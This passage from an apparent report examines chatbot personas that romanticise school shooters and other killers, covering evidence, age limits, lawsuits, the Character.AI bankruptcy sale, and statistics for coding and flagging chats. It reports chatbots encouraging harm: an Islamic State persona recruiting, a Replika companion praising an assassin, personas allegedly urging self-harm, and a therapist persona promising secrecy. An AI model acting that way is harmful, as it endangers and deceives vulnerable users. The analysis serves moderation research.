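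Some school attackers have taken part in such fandoms, but their membership doesn't prove that the fandom led them to attack. A fandom may well encourage a few people by showing them that killers become famous and loved, but people already drawn to violence may also seek it out. Studying only attackers also leaves out members who hurt nobody. Suppose a fandom has 50,000 members and five of them carry out attacks. Even if those five were the only attackers that year, 9,999 out of every 10,000 members attacked nobody, and nobody could tell from these figures what the five would have done without the fandom.

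There is even less evidence about personas. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, a Character.AI persona of an Islamic State commander tried to recruit Jonathan Hall, Britain's reviewer of terrorism law. Hall also made a short-lived persona of Osama bin Laden, which readily professed extremist beliefs. These examples show what such personas will write, but Hall was an unlikely recruit, and he was careful not to claim that the threat had already become real.

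The best-known case of a companion persona encouraging an attacker did not involve a simulated perpetrator. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow to kill the Queen, had told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. But he seems to have been planning an attack for months before the chats began. According to another GNET article, which discusses several attacks from 2025 and 2026, general-purpose chatbots may feed grievance and fixation even when no extremist is directing them. Neither Chail's case nor these attacks show how a simulated Lanza affects users.

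Nobody knows whether a romantic persona of a school shooter makes its users more dangerous. A platform can delete the persona without knowing this, because the persona treats the murder of children as part of a boyfriend's charm, and bereaved families can come across it.

### Age limits and lawsuits

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, the company limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit. Nolan reports that the company was responding at least partly to questions from regulators and was also facing several lawsuits.

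The ban stopped the teenagers it identified from chatting with characters, but they could still use them to make videos, stories and streams. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that they could also generate images and reread old chats. In March 2026, youth accounts could still find "Epstein Island Adventure", read its description and make pictures from it, according to Gadget Review.

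The ban also depends on knowing who is a teenager. At first the company estimated users' ages partly from the characters they chose to talk to, a method bound to misjudge some users. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the ban a "good first step" but asked how the company would check ages without invading privacy, and what would happen to young people who had become dependent on their characters.

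The lawsuits were about suicide, self-harm and sexual abuse, and none seems to have depended on a persona of a mass killer. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The company settled her case and several others in 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question in her case. Kentucky's attorney general has sued separately. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that suit's claim that personas encouraged users to starve and injure themselves, but Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026.

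New laws don't directly address admiration for killers either. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to remind minors that they are talking to software. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that users make and share. The Act requires platforms to act against illegal material, including terrorist content, and to protect children from material that encourages serious violence. These duties probably cover a persona that invites a user to copy a shooting, but they may not cover one that is only sentimental about the shooter.

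Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at over $32 million. The buyer will receive users' chat histories, but not the accounts of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That exception may not cover teenagers who passed as adults. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

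### Coding a sample of conversations

To learn how people use perpetrator personas, a platform has to read some of the conversations. It should choose them at random, because the ones users report or share are likely to be unusually dramatic. If 1% of chats are admiring, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten, and estimating the admiring share to within 0.3 percentage points requires reading about 4,200. The platform can collect more examples for training software by oversampling personas of mass shooters, but it must correct for the oversampling before using those chats to estimate how common admiration is.

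Two trained raters read each conversation separately and give it one of four codes:

- *Critical*: the user challenges or condemns the perpetrator.
- *Neutral*: the user asks for facts or reasons without taking a side.
- *Exculpatory*: the user reduces the perpetrator's blame, for example by saying that bullies caused the shooting.
- *Admiring*: the user praises the perpetrator or the crimes, or treats him as someone to love or imitate.

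Raters should code the persona's messages separately from the user's, because a simulated Lanza may boast while the user argues with him, and that user has done nothing wrong. Raters also need written rules for sarcasm, for chats that change direction halfway through, and for users who are plainly writing a villain in a story.

Raters agree on some conversations by luck. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

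κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of conversations on which the raters agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 328 of 400 conversations, Po is 0.82. If each rater codes 25% as critical, 50% as neutral, 10% as exculpatory and 15% as admiring, squaring those shares and adding them gives a Pe of 0.345. κ is then 0.475 ÷ 0.655, or about 0.73. Many researchers would accept that, though the usual cut-offs are only conventions.

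The correction matters most when a code is rare. Suppose each rater marks ten of 1,000 random chats as admiring, but only five are the same chats. The raters agree on 99% of the chats, yet κ is only about 0.49. A company could truthfully advertise 99% agreement even though each rater confirmed only half of the other's admiring chats.

When agreement is poor, the raters should discuss the disputed cases, rewrite the rules and test them on new conversations. The exculpatory code will probably cause the most disagreement, because it can be hard to tell whether a user who explains a shooting is also excusing it.

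The platform can then use the coded conversations to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts the rest. It should test the classifier on conversations from personas and months that were not in the training data. Otherwise the classifier may treat any mention of Columbine as admiration and still do well on the test. The platform should also test the classifier separately in each language.

### Why most flags are wrong

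Suppose people have 1,000,000 chats with perpetrator personas, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are admiring. The classifier detects 90% of those, correctly flagging 9,000 and missing 1,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000, adding 49,500 false flags. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flags are correct.

Nothing has gone wrong with the classifier. There are so many ordinary chats that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the admiring chats put together. The result changes a great deal with the false-alarm rate and with which million chats the platform examines:

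| Admiring chats | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

The third row might describe a scan of every chat on a large platform, and the last row a scan of shooter personas made for romance. The same software is nearly useless for the first scan and fairly reliable for the second, so a platform should narrow down the personas before it examines any chats.

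Automatic bans would be indefensible in the first case. They would also fall hardest on people who study the subject most. If each innocent chat has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, a history student who has 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring three flags before anyone looks at her account lowers her chance of a mistaken review to about 8%. But the false flags may not be independent, because if one of her habits triggers a false flag, it will probably do so repeatedly.

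Human review helps, but spending three minutes on each of the 58,500 flags would take 2,925 hours, most of it on chats that broke no rule. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judge 95% of both the true and the false flags correctly, they will uphold 8,550 true flags and 2,475 false ones, so more than a fifth of the penalties will still be wrong.

The platform can avoid much of this by using the flags to find personas instead of users. Suppose two personas have 500 chats each. If 1% of the chats with the first are admiring, the classifier will flag about 29 of its chats. If half of the chats with the second are admiring, it will flag about 238. The second persona stands out, even though a single flag is unreliable. A reviewer can then read its public page and have a test conversation with it, without opening anyone's private chats. The test conversation is important because there may be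 little else to examine. Only 33% of the personas in Lee and Joseph's collection had a long description, and only 4% had a full definition.

The raw flag rate also makes admiration look more common than it is. In the first case, the classifier flags 5.85% of chats, nearly six times the true share. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates gives the true share: (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. But if the real false-alarm rate were 5.5%, the same flag rate would imply that only about 0.4% of chats were admiring. A platform that publishes such an estimate should also publish this uncertainty.

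### What happens to the chats afterwards

People tell personas things they would tell nobody else, sometimes because the persona invites them to. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI therapist persona that promised to keep everything "just between you and me". Users' private conversations then went up for sale with the rest of the platform. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the data also included risk scores for users.

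A label such as "admires mass killers" would be dangerous to leave in a user's file, especially if it had an 85% chance of being wrong. The platform should tell users that it samples conversations, remove names before raters see them, and delete the chats once raters have coded them. It can keep flag counts for each persona without keeping them for each user.

Someone who describes a plan to kill people needs a different response, and trained staff should see those messages quickly. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT in June 2025 over violent conversations. Employees argued about whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. In early 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Futurism reports. The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time, but the ban did nothing to protect anyone outside the chat. Admiration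 for past killers is a poor guide to which users need this response, since most admirers plan nothing and a person with a plan may never mention an earlier killer.

### Removing, relabelling, redesigning or hiding a persona

A company should remove a persona that celebrates a killer, but deleting only the examples in a reporter's email works badly. A moderator who finds a romantic persona of Adam Lanza should also check the maker's other personas and search for copies. Those checks would probably have uncovered the account with 24 personas of killers. The company should also keep the persona's text for a while in case the maker appeals.

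Removal can also send people elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that users banned from large platforms went looking for sites with fewer restrictions. Dozens of home-made chatbot platforms have appeared, and the developer of one told the Bureau that users sent very sensitive data and that he still needed to "encrypt everything asap". This is a good reason not to ban users hastily, but a weaker reason to keep the personas, because many people who would click on a killer's persona in a search result won't go to another site to find it.

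Relabelling takes little effort and mostly suits personas that are misleading rather than admiring, such as satire listed under history. A warning may help users who want to avoid disturbing material, and some makers already add one voluntarily, but it won't make a persona that praises a perpetrator educational. Harrison Dupré describes Character.AI personas whose profiles claimed skill in "suicide prevention" but that drew users into role-plays romanticising suicide. In Green and Brock's study, labels also did little to change what readers took from a story about a murder.

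Some personas need *redesign*. If a maker wants to explain Stalin's terror but has built a Stalin who wins every argument, the platform can hide the persona until the maker adds sources and a narrator. Many makers won't do this work, and their personas will stay hidden. A romance with a school shooter can't be redesigned, because its users come only for the romance.

To lower a persona's visibility, the platform stops recommending it, leaves it out of search results and hides its chat count. This suits borderline cases and personas awaiting review, since wrongly hiding a persona does less damage than wrongly deleting it. But it has less effect on a fandom whose members share links among themselves, and Graphika found that enthusiasts also browse personas through outside catalogues. The platform should tell the maker what it has done so that she can appeal. For users under 18, it should hide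 the description and the image tools as well as the chat.

Nobody seems to have tested which of these measures works best. A platform could find out by randomly giving half of its borderline personas a label and lowering the visibility of the other half. After three months it could compare how many people used each persona, what share of the chats were admiring, and how many copies had appeared. It would have to leave out the personas its rules already require it to remove, and it couldn't see what users did after they left for another site.
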